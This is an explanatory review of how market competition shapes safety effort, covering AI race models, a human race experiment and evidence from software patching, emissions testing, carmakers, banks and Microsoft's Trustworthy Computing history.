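At low risk, the firms race. At high risk, only restraint is stable, and at intermediate risk, either can happen. Faster safety progress, more patient firms and visible capabilities all favour restraint, while secret progress lets a firm build a lead before its rival can respond. In the restrained equilibrium, the leader waits but the laggard always races to catch up, since only the leader's technology creates risk. In the 2005 model, by contrast, the laggard is discouraged from innovating.

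In this model, safety research progresses at the same rate whatever the firms do, so its amount cannot peak. Competition changes only how much time there is for the research.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models such a race between three developers, who divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each developer uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research and 5 per cent for safety research, and the race takes 18 months. The risk of catastrophe along the way is 75 per cent, a judgement taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

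If the developers chose one research share to maximise their joint payoff, the race would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6 per cent. They do not do so because arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning commercial leadership, and because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, since the rest falls on its rivals.

Gan separates the two forces by removing them one at a time. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and coordination. If each developer first has to count all of its own danger, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. The contest's share of the gap averages 65 per cent across the two orders. When the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the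 contest's share is 69 per cent if it is removed first, 20 per cent if it is removed second, and 44 per cent on average. The contest's large role partly reflects Gan's assumption about its strength, which was chosen so that developers would spend 50 per cent on capability research.

Adding developers makes the race faster. Two developers would spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research, three would spend 50 per cent, and four would spend 95 per cent, leaving only the fixed 5 per cent for safety. This assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same, so each developer's share of it shrinks as rivals join.

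If instead each new developer adds its own danger, each one is under the most pressure to race when there are three. On Gan's formula, a developer would accept another month of delay only if it cut cumulative risk by at least 7.5 per cent with two developers, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. In his calculations, however, total risk rises with every developer added from one to five.

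The effect of extra safety work depends on where its computing power comes from. Gan raises the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent for every developer and takes the difference from the share that serves customers. By his formulas, the risk would fall from 75 to about 46 per cent if capability research stayed at 50 per cent. But because the race is now safer, the developers speed up. They raise capability research to 75 per cent, which leaves nothing for customers, and the risk ends at 53.6 per cent.

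If the extra 20 points came out of capability research and customers kept their 45 per cent, the same formulas give a risk of about 36 per cent and a race of 21 months. Developers would not choose this split, since each would gain by moving computing power back to capability research. A rule on the safety share alone would therefore achieve less than a rule that also covers speed. The calculation leaves out revenue from customers, which in reality would stop developers from cutting them off entirely.

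One developer slowing down alone doesn't achieve much either. If it cuts capability research almost to zero, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls only to 57 per cent. If developers published all their capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and everyone would move at the coordinated pace. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and publication also helps foreign developers, whom the model omits.

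### Races with human players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested racing behaviour on 338 people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

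The data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players took about as many risks with a maximum of 90 per cent as with 60, and those who were more willing to gamble in a separate test were not clearly less safe in the race. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round raised the odds of a player making an unsafe choice by roughly 80 per cent.

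The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. If both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that each step behind slightly lowered those odds. Winners also tended to have made more unsafe choices than losers, which suggests that unsafe choices helped them win.

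Every race had two players and the same payoffs, so the experiment cannot show whether safety peaks at intermediate competition. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas disasters in the models are shared.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used language models as players and varied the number of players from three to five. How players behaved when ahead or behind depended on the model and the personality it had been told to adopt, and did not change steadily with group size. The results are exploratory, and models that could repeat the rules did not always keep track of the race.

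### Does safety really cost speed?

Most of these models assume that any time spent on safety is lost to capability, which is too strict because some safety work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also makes AI models more useful. Emery and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and co-authors in which safety work and research progress complement each other.

In the researcher example, suppose a quarter of every safety researcher's work also adds to speed. The best safety share then rises by a third however many firms compete, from 50 to 67 per cent with one firm and from 37.5 to 50 per cent with three. The share still falls as rivals enter. It would stop falling only if safety work helped a firm win the race about as much as capability work does, which may be true of reducing hallucinations but is hardly true of safeguards that restrict customers.

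The other objection, which Fudenberg and Koh mention as a warning from critics, is that government action to slow development could mainly protect existing firms and their profits. The models give this some support. Gan's coordinated pace maximises the developers' joint payoff, which leaves out their customers. A common limit would also preserve the current order of the developers, which benefits whoever is ahead.

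Bueno de Mesquita says in his interview with the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support common rules partly because the rules free them from having to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors. A developer's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule would help or harm the public.

The objection is strongest against proposals to reduce the number of developers. A merger gives the remaining firms more power over prices whether or not it improves safety, and the models give different results on whether it does. Going from four firms to two lowers the danger when firms divide a fixed pool of resources, but raises it in Polborn's model, where competitors are most reckless when there are two of them.

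## How competition affects safety spending in other industries

Nobody has published a long data series on safety research at AI companies, so the closest evidence comes from other industries where firms spend to prevent harm. If the theory is right, competition should encourage this spending when buyers want the protection and can see it, and discourage it when buyers would rather do without it.

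### Patching security flaws

Software security is a good example of protection that buyers want. When someone discovers a flaw that attackers could use, the vendor (the company that makes the program) has to write and release a patch. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, treated the time this takes as a measure of quality. One flaw can affect several vendors, so they used data on many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003 to compare flaws that affected different numbers of vendors.

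*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), an earlier version of the study, estimated that competition brought patches forward by 52 days on average, because customers can compare how quickly vendors of similar products respond. It estimated that a second effect brought patches forward by about 24 days. The first vendor to release a patch reveals the flaw to attackers, so every other vendor with the same flaw has to hurry, even one that sells a different kind of product. The published version found both effects.

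Vendors with larger sales patched faster, by about 2.5 days for every 10 per cent of extra sales. A patch costs about the same to write however many customers use it, so a large vendor gets more from it. A new rival takes sales away, which offsets some of the benefit of competition. If the relationship holds for larger changes, a vendor that lost half its sales would patch about 18 days later, cancelling about a third of the 52 days gained from competition.

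Models from several AI developers also share flaws, and one developer's fix could show attackers where to look in the others' models. But customers can check a software patch more easily than the safety of an AI model. A patch has a release date and closes a known hole, while retraining a model to refuse a dangerous request may only make it harder to get the model to comply.

Fast patching is also weak evidence that a product was safe at release. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First Fix Later*, showed with a model that cheap patching encourages vendors to release earlier with more bugs, especially in large markets. A monopolist in their model releases a product with fewer bugs, but later than would be best for society. AI developers that host their own models can update them for every customer at once, so they have the same incentive to release early and fix problems afterward.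 But a patch cannot undo a serious accident, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### A peak in browser security

The nearest thing to an inverted U in safety spending itself comes from web browsers. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, modelled firms that give their product away and earn a fixed amount from each user, as browser makers do through search advertising. Users choose only by security, and each firm's share of them equals its share of the industry's total security effort. Some users are loyal and never switch. A firm that provides security level s pays φs²/2, where φ (phi) sets how expensive security is. With n firms, each chooses

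s = √((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ)

where B is the share of users who are loyal and a is the revenue per user. A monopolist spends nothing, because everyone needs a browser and has no other to choose. If no users are loyal, the formula gives these results:

| Firms | Security of each browser (two firms = 100) | Spending by each firm, as a share of the industry's revenue | Spending by all firms, as a share of the industry's revenue |
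|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 94 | 11.1% | 33% |
| 4 | 87 | 9.4% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 80 | 8.0% | 40% |
| 10 | 60 | 4.5% | 45% |

The security of each browser peaks with two firms, but the industry's total spending rises with every new firm. Users benefit only from work on the browser they use, so the security of each browser is the better measure for them. For safety research that everyone can share, total spending would be the better measure, provided that the firms do not all do the same work.

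Jo then studied 586 browser flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016. Vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, with fewer firms holding most of it. But this effect shrank when one vendor was very dominant, and for a given number of firms, a more dominant vendor patched more slowly. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024), used data from 2009 to 2018 and found the same. Jo notes that dominance does not always make a vendor slow. Microsoft had about 87 per cent of the desktop operating system market in 2017, and it patched the flaw behind that year's WannaCry attack two months before the attack began.

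The data support only part of the curve. Browsers had several competing vendors throughout, so nobody could observe the jump from no security under a monopolist to the peak with two firms. All the vendors also shared one market, so concentration varied only over time, and its effect is hard to separate from anything else that changed browser security over the decade.

Jo's result seems to contradict the 52-day result that Arora and colleagues found, since users want security in both cases. The two studies may have measured different kinds of competition. Arora and colleagues counted vendors with the same flaw, whose responses customers can compare directly. Jo measured how the whole market was divided, and few people compare browsers by how fast they get patches. If so, competition improves security mainly when customers can compare how vendors respond to flaws.

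Like the market for free chatbots, the model has a few firms competing for users who pay nothing. But its firms compete only on security, while AI developers also compete on capability. Its monopolist would spend money on security if that attracted new users, as safety might in AI, where many people and businesses have not yet adopted the technology.

### Emissions tests that customers want to pass

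Competition gives a much less favourable result when buyers would rather avoid the protection. New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test, which private businesses, mostly garages, carry out. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Owners have to pay for repairs if their cars fail, but a polluting car that passes harms everyone else.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted the other stations within 0.2 miles of each one and compared pass rates, allowing for the car's model, age and mileage, as well as area and year. Stations have a reason to be lenient, because they earn far more from a customer's repairs over the years than from a test. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same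 station the next year.

Each extra station nearby raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points before these adjustments and 0.09 after them. About 7 per cent of cars fail, so with one more rival nearby, a station passes roughly 1 in 100 of the cars that should fail. The pass rate rose with each nearby rival up to about the sixth, though by less each time. Stations with no rivals nearby were the strictest, and nothing suggests that strictness peaks at an intermediate number of rivals.

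The best evidence that stations were cheating comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets some indicators that take a lot of driving to restore. New York accepted two unset indicators in cars from 2000 or earlier and only one in newer cars, which made the trick easier with older cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones. If stations with more rivals had better-maintained cars to test, the newer cars should have passed more often too.

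Another check is less convincing. Some stations, such as those run by police departments and utilities, test only their own vehicles and have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues report that these stations did not become more lenient when others were nearby. But their estimates imply that the pass rate at these stations fell by about 0.8 points with each extra station, about nine times as much as it rose at ordinary stations. The pass rate should not change at stations that don't compete, so areas with more stations probably differ in some way that the adjustments missed.

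An extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.29 points at new stations, compared with 0.07 at established ones. Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations lead a race to the bottom. But new stations with no rivals nearby were nearly one point stricter than established ones. By these estimates, they become more lenient only when they have at least five rivals nearby, and the average station has fewer than two.

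The effect of competition is also small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies of an older type of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that stations passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. One more neighbouring station adds only about one percentage point. The customer's wish to pass explains much more of the cheating than the number of rivals does. Cheating continued even though the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

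AI developers are in a similar position when a safeguard stops a customer from doing something that could harm others. A customer whose request one model refuses can try another, just as a driver can try another garage. But New York's fixed prices leave garages few ways to compete besides leniency, while AI developers can also compete on price and ability. Leniency should therefore matter less in AI, although developers still have an incentive to offer it.

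The firms that test AI models may be the closer match. If developers choose and pay their own outside evaluators, having more evaluators could make evaluations more lenient. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar finding by Becker and Milbourn about bond ratings, which bond issuers pay for. After a third agency entered the market, ratings went up and became less accurate.

Competition does not always lead to misconduct. Thanassoulis (2022) showed in a model that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by serving a niche, or if the misconduct provokes a strong emotional reaction. An AI developer might build a business around customers who want strict safeguards, such as hospitals or banks. The safeguards would protect people from harm when those customers use AI, but not when other customers choose a laxer developer.

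### Cars that look clean and cars that are clean

Carmakers have been on both sides of the distinction, because some buyers care about pollution and some don't. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, adapted the 2005 model to this case. Two firms start each period level, and one of them gets a chance to develop a cleaner product. Its chance of success is

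z = Δ(1 − γ^−δ) / κ

where Δ is competition, as before, γ (gamma) is how many times cleaner the new product is, δ (delta) is how much buyers care, and κ (kappa) is the cost of research. If buyers don't care at all, δ is zero and nobody does clean research, however tough competition is.

Suppose an innovation halves emissions and κ is 0.5. If δ is 0.1, buyers will pay about 7 per cent more for the cleaner car, and raising competition from its minimum to its maximum raises the chance of success from 7 to 13 per cent. If δ is 0.3, buyers will pay about 23 per cent more, and the chance rises from 19 to 38 per cent. Competition adds nearly three times as much clean research in the second case. The model cannot produce a peak, because firms start every period level with each other, so there is no laggard for competition to discourage.

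To test this, Aghion and colleagues compared the patents of 7,060 firms in the car sector in 1998–2002 and 2008–2012. They counted patents for electric and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. They used surveys in 25 countries to measure how willing people were to pay higher taxes or prices, or give up income, to protect the environment. For each firm, they weighted each country's survey results by the share of the firm's earlier patents filed there, as a sign of where it sold its products. They measured competition by the profit margins of firms outside each company's own narrow sector, so that a company's successful invention would not distort its measure of competition.

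At the average level of competition, clean patents grew 16 per cent faster than dirty ones where environmental concern was one standard deviation higher. Where competition was also one standard deviation higher, the gap was 20 per cent. The estimated effect of competition alone was about 1 per cent, with a standard error of 4. This is the most direct evidence that the effect of competition depends on what buyers want, because it compares firms within one industry rather than across industries as different as software and garages.

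It is less clear whether competition produced more clean research or only less dirty research. About two-thirds of the extra effect in the main test came from slower growth in dirty patents, and the part from clean patents was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But when Aghion and colleagues looked at each firm separately in each country, almost all of the effect came from clean patents. The evidence that competition shifts the share of research towards what buyers want is therefore better than the evidence that it increases the amount of that research.

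Over the decade studied, prices and laws affected the clean share of patents far more than buyers' environmental attitudes did. The share rose by about 35 percentage points, while environmental concern fell in most of the countries. By the study's estimates, fuel prices, which doubled, account for about 21 points of the rise, and environmental policy for nearly all of the rest. Changes in buyers' attitudes and competition together lowered the share by about one point.

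Competition can increase pollution even when each car gets cleaner, because lower prices lead people to drive more. In the model, when clean research is moderately expensive, total pollution is highest at an intermediate level of competition, which is the opposite of safety peaking there. Cheaper AI could similarly increase total harm if each use became safer but people used it much more.

Some people evidently pay more to protect strangers from pollution, but nobody has yet shown that AI customers do the same. Car buyers and their neighbours can see that a car is electric. AI customers have no such visible sign that a developer is careful, and other people learn little about them from the model they choose.

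The diesel scandal shows more clearly what happens when buyers cannot tell how much a car pollutes. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that detected a laboratory test and changed how the car behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a later study that compared the on-road emissions of many carmakers' vehicles with the legal standards. Carmakers that faced fiercer competition cheated more, whether the researchers measured competition by market share or by the number of similar models available to buyers. Many garage customers in New York presumably asked for the cheating there, but car buyers did not ask for it and could not detect it, though it spared them some of the costs of a cleaner engine.

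Less competition did not solve the problem either. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The companies had coordinated, among other things, the size of the tanks for the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides, since bigger tanks take up boot space. An agreement among AI developers on safety standards could likewise keep them from doing more than the law requires, unless outsiders can check its terms.

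### Bank failures

Banking is the best-known case in which theory predicts the most safety at an intermediate level of competition. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) derived a U-shaped relation between the number of banks and the risk that a bank fails, which means an inverted U for safety. Competition lowers the interest rates that borrowers pay, so they keep more of the profit from a sound project, have less reason to gamble, and default less often. But lower rates also leave the bank with less income from good loans to cover its losses on bad ones.

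Suppose a bank lends 100, owes depositors 100, and recovers half of any loan that fails. At 10 per cent interest, it survives until about 17 per cent of its loans fail. At 4 per cent, it survives only until about 7 per cent fail. Competition lowers interest rates, which shrinks this cushion but also reduces defaults. When there are few banks, the fall in defaults can matter more, so that adding banks makes each one safer, but when there are many, the smaller cushion matters more.

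Tests on Spanish banks give mixed results. In *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?*, Jimenez, Lopez and Saurina (2013) found support for the U when they measured competition by market concentration. When they used the Lerner index for loans, they found instead that banks with more market power took less risk. This fits an older theory that banks expecting large future profits are more careful because they have more to lose by failing. In their 2010 working paper, they had found no effect of concentration on risk, so the evidence for the U depends on how they set up the test.

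*How does bank competition affect credit risk?* (Martín-Oliver, Ruano and Salas-Fumás, 2020) looked at individual loans to Spanish companies between 1992 and 2007 and found that loans were less risky where banks competed more. This agrees with the first half of the theory, that cheaper loans make borrowers more careful. It does not test the second half, because a bank with safer loans can still fail if its margins are too thin. The data also end just before the financial crisis, when thin margins would have mattered most.

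The argument about future profits applies to AI developers too. A company worth a trillion dollars has a lot to lose from an accident that would destroy it, but tougher competition lowers its future profits and so weakens its reason to be careful. This incentive is also weaker for a developer that expects to lose the race, and it does not cover harms to outsiders that leave the company intact. Banks get much of their safety from holding capital and lending cautiously, which regulators can measure. AI developers have no equivalent of a capital ratio, so a regulator that wanted them to keep a larger safety cushion would first have to decide what to measure.

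## Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing initiative

Early in 2002, Microsoft stopped work on Windows for about two months so that its engineers could look for security flaws. A simple reading of the escape-competition effect would predict little such effort, because Microsoft dominated the market for desktop operating systems and earned very high profits. Microsoft's documents and its staff's recollections show how one firm decided to spend heavily on security, which the studies of patching across many vendors cannot show.

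### The worms of 2001

In July 2001, the Code Red worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. It got in through Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's program for running websites. Another worm, Nimda, attacked IIS in September.

Gartner, a technology advisory firm, urged businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives to IIS immediately. Its analyst John Pescatore told eWeek, in *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*, that businesses hit by both had proved they could not keep up with IIS's security problems.

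Prettejohn (2001) reported in *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey* that most makers of competing web servers ran offers aimed at IIS users. About 131,000 sites left IIS, apparently within a month, and most moved to Apache, a free program that had no campaign to attract them. But the sites that left were only about 1.5 per cent of those that had used Microsoft's software the month before, and the number using it still rose by about 700,000.

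### The Gates memo

*Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reports that in late September and early October, the Windows division reviewed its security tools and held calls with key customers around the world. The engineers working on .NET, Microsoft's new platform for building software and web services, went further by pausing development, training everyone in security and searching for more flaws, as the security specialist Michael Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). In December, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, the company's chairman and chief software architect.

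In a memo to all employees on 15 January 2002, Gates made Trustworthy Computing the company's highest priority. He meant computing as available, reliable and secure as electricity or the telephone. When employees had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces the memo in full.

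Gates said the initiative was needed because customers would not use .NET if they did not trust it. He also said that the attacks of 11 September and recent viruses had shown how important it was to protect critical infrastructure, and that Microsoft's reputation had become more vulnerable because a flaw in one product affected how customers saw the whole company. He did not mention losing customers to a rival, and he named Linux and Unix only as other systems with security problems.

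Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted Trustworthy Computing as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it was more likely to succeed than the others, partly because it came from the company's top executive.

### Stopping work on Windows

Steve Lipner, who managed Microsoft's security programme for Windows, told DevX that about four of his staff trained 8,500 people in the last week of January, filling a room for 950 people ten times. From 1 February, everyone who contributed to Windows worked only on security. They listed the ways an attacker might get in, reviewed code, attacked their own software and looked for features they could switch off.

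Lipner described the work as chaotic in *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, an interview with Infosecurity Magazine. His group stayed only one step ahead of the developers, and he came to see trying to turn developers into penetration testers, who look for flaws by attacking a system, as one of the group's biggest mistakes. Microsoft had set aside February for the review, but Computerworld Australia's *Gates updates customers trustworthy computing* reports that it took twice as long as expected. *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) reports that the halt lasted 10 to 12 weeks and also delayed updates to Windows XP and Windows 2000.

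In July 2002, Gates put the cost at more than $100 million, most of it from the halt in writing code (Fisher 2002, *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*). By January 2003, Microsoft put it at $200 million and had trained some 11,000 engineers (Internet News, *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003*). That is about $18,000 per engineer, or roughly ten weeks of a programmer's pay, so the figure probably leaves out any sales that Microsoft lost by delaying Windows Server 2003.

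### From a single push to a routine

More worms spread in 2003. Slammer attacked SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, in January, and Blaster attacked Windows itself in August. Microsoft had already released patches for the flaws they used, but many customers had not installed them. The flaw that Blaster used was also in Windows Server 2003, so the review had missed it.

Lipner recalls that in 2004 senior managers agreed to make security work compulsory for almost every product. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, ended the discussion before the scheduled meeting time was up. The new process, the Security Development Lifecycle, took effect on 1 July 2004.

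*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes Microsoft's process for developing secure software. Each product team has an adviser from a central security team. While designing a product, the team lists what attackers might want and how they could reach it. While writing the code, it uses tools that scan for common errors and others that feed the program malformed data to see whether it fails. Once the product works, the team reviews and tests it again. The central team conducts a final security review two to six months before completion, so people outside the product team judge whether the software is ready.

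The rules covered software that handled personal data, connected to the internet or ran in organisations. They exempted products such as stand-alone games for very young children.

### Did the software become safer?

Microsoft compared Windows Server 2003 with Windows 2000, which it had built without the new process. For the first 320 days after release, Microsoft reported 9 bulletins about serious flaws in Windows Server 2003, compared with 40 for Windows 2000, a reduction of 78 per cent. Over the first year, Microsoft (2005) reported 63 per cent fewer serious vulnerabilities. Over the first two and a half years, a later Microsoft count showed a total of 49, compared with 84 for Windows 2000, a reduction of 42 per cent. Microsoft did not count the same thing each time, since one bulletin can cover several flaws, but the improvement looks smaller over the longer period.

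The counts have other weaknesses. Microsoft had no "important" rating when it released Windows 2000, so its staff later re-rated the old bulletins, according to *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (Microsoft, 2004). The number of known flaws also depends on how many people look for them. If more researchers were examining Windows in 2004 than in 2001, the comparison understates the improvement. Lipner and Howard wrote that it was too early to make conclusive claims.

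Microsoft's web server, IIS, provides clearer evidence. Pescatore had complained that patches for it arrived "almost weekly" (Redmond Channel Partner, *Gartner*, 2001). Microsoft released IIS 6 with Windows Server 2003 and issued only one security bulletin for it in the next two years, about a component that was off by default. Part of this improvement came from switching features off, which protects customers who don't need them but doesn't fix any flaws for those who do.

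Lipner also cites a test by an outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, who fed malformed data to different versions of Office. He found almost a hundred bugs in Office 2003 and seven in Office 2010. This comparison is better than one based on bulletins because it does not depend on how many people were looking for bugs. The programme probably made Microsoft's software safer, though no one can say by how much.

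### Did monopoly profits pay for it?

On the Schumpeterian view, Microsoft invested in security because it was rich and sure of keeping the benefits. It certainly had the money, with operating income of $13.22 billion on revenue of $32.19 billion in the year to June 2003, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Revenue Up*. That is a margin of 41 per cent, compared with a maximum of 13 per cent in the British industries that Aghion and colleagues studied. The $200 million that Microsoft reported spending on security was about 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue.

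If profits were the cause, though, the effort should have started earlier. Microsoft was already very profitable when it released Windows 2000 with IIS switched on by default. *Microsoft Locks Barn Door 2003; Horse Still Inside* (Seltzer, 2003) cites insiders who said that some of Microsoft's largest customers had suggested removing IIS from the default installation while testing the system, but Microsoft kept it. Profits also didn't surge just before the change. In the year to June 2002, revenue rose by $3.07 billion, but operating expenses rose by $2.88 billion (Microsoft, *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*).

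This explanation also predicts that Microsoft would protect its most profitable products first. Those were desktop Windows and Office, but the order was different:

| Product | Microsoft's position | Security work |
|---|---|---|
| .NET and its programming tools | New platform that needed users | Paused development for reviews in late 2001 |
| Windows Server 2003, including IIS | Far behind Apache in web servers | Halt of early 2002, then a final review before release |
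| Windows XP | Dominant on desktops | Review of its first major update during the same halt |
| Office | Dominant | Review after the one for Windows |
| SQL Server and Exchange (email) | Strong rivals | Security push before a later update to each |
| Windows Vista | Dominant on desktops | First full operating system built under the lifecycle from the start, about five years after XP |

Market power may also have helped because few desktop customers could switch to a rival during a two-month halt, so the delay harmed Microsoft less than it would have harmed a company in a close race.

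### Did rivals force it?

If rivalry was the cause, we would expect Microsoft to have started with the products whose customers could most easily leave. The table fits this fairly well. In October 2001, Apache ran about 57 per cent of websites and Microsoft's software 29 per cent. Many companies ran Apache on Linux, a free operating system. In 2003, Microsoft's finance chief ranked Linux and other non-commercial software as "risk number two", according to eWeek's *Microsoft Weighs Challenges Ahead*.

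Microsoft later used security to compete. Its staff published comparisons of flaw counts in IIS 6 and Apache, and Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps "Many Eyes"* argued that the company's development process made Windows safer than Linux for servers. These comparisons show that Microsoft thought security could win sales where buyers had a choice. They are weaker evidence of why the programme began, because companies advertise their strengths regardless of why they developed them.

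However, Apache was already a rival before 2001, and Microsoft had not made security its priority. The worms exposed a hidden difference in quality to customers through infected computers and emergency repairs. Because buyers could then compare the products, competition could push Microsoft to improve security.

The worms also attacked servers, so a company that only wanted to prevent another embarrassment would have started with servers too. The order was also partly due to chance. Lipner and Howard explain that Microsoft held its security push late in the development of Windows Server 2003 because the product had reached that stage when managers decided to act.

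The investment did not restore Microsoft's share of websites, which was 21 per cent in September 2004, according to The Register, while Apache's had risen to 68 per cent. eWeek later reported that the shares were stable at about 20 and 67 per cent. These surveys count site names, so a hosting company with thousands of tiny sites counts far more than a bank with one, and the results show little about Microsoft's paying customers. Better security may have prevented larger losses, but the figures give no sign that it attracted new users.

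The case also fits the 2005 model poorly. Microsoft was a laggard in web server security, and in the model tougher competition discourages laggards from investing, but Microsoft invested heavily. Unlike a laggard in the model, it had profits from other products, and it sold IIS as part of an operating system whose reputation was at stake.

### Did customers and reputation force it?

Microsoft might also have acted because its largest customers were angry and its reputation was suffering, whether or not those customers could have switched to a competitor. Lipner remembers "a lot of embarrassment and a lot of customer upset" over the worms of 2001 and 2003, and says the company could not accept leaving the problem alone. Most of the reasons Gates gives in the memo are of this kind.

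This explanation fits the timing best. The .NET review and the memo followed Code Red and Nimda within months, and the compulsory lifecycle followed Slammer and Blaster. Thurrott traced the halt in Windows development partly to an executive's reaction to an embarrassing flaw discovered in late 2001. The flaw was in Universal Plug and Play, a Windows XP feature that helps devices find each other. XP had no close rival on the desktop, but Microsoft still included it in the halt, which is the best evidence that rivalry was not the whole cause.

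But complaints alone had not been enough in 2000, when large customers wanted IIS removed from the default installation. By late 2001, some customers were leaving. A company that sold software for moving websites off IIS said that IBM and HP banned IIS on networks connected to the internet. Prettejohn found that only 3 of several hundred IBM sites used it, though HP plainly did not enforce any ban. Customers' anger matters more when they can switch to another product, so competition probably strengthened the pressure even if it did not start it.

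Public attacks therefore best explain why Microsoft acted when it did. Rivalry may explain why it turned to servers early, but the worms would have led it to do so anyway. Profits explain how Microsoft could afford to stop work and why it had little fear of losing desktop customers by doing so.

### After the pressure eased

In September 2014, Microsoft moved the Trustworthy Computing group into its cloud division and sent its privacy staff to the engineering and legal departments. Scott Charney, the group's head, wrote in Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014) that he had designed the change and that the company was not losing its commitment. He argued that a process built for boxed software released every three years did not suit constantly changing cloud services. His group kept responsibility for the lifecycle across the company.

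Nine years later, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's cloud email. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the US government's account of what went wrong.

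The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to prove that a login was genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But after a large cloud outage that year, it stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had not finished a system to replace them automatically. The key was meant only for personal accounts, but another flaw allowed it to open government and business accounts too. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using a detailed access log that Microsoft sold only with a premium service.

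The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and concluded that the company had drifted from the principles in Gates's memo. It advised managers to consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially, which is close to what Gates had ordered in 2002.

The Board also found that Google, Amazon and Oracle, which compete with Microsoft in cloud computing, had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, relied as far as possible on credentials that it recorded in a database when it issued them, so it could reject a forgery. Competition had not pushed Microsoft to adopt similar controls, probably because customers cannot see how a cloud company handles its keys. Google had rebuilt its systems in response to a 2009 attack by hackers, not mainly to beat a competitor, and Microsoft's large investments in security also followed attacks.

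### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, four months after it disclosed the intrusion. By April 2025, the initiative had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 374,000 months of work, some 20 times the roughly 17,000 used in the halt of 2002, which took 8,500 people two months.

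Microsoft called its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects a similar claim because the company did not halt development of its main products as it had in 2002. The disagreement is partly about whether to measure the total labour put into security or its share of all labour. Microsoft put far more labour into SFI, but in 2002 the Windows division worked almost entirely on security for two months.

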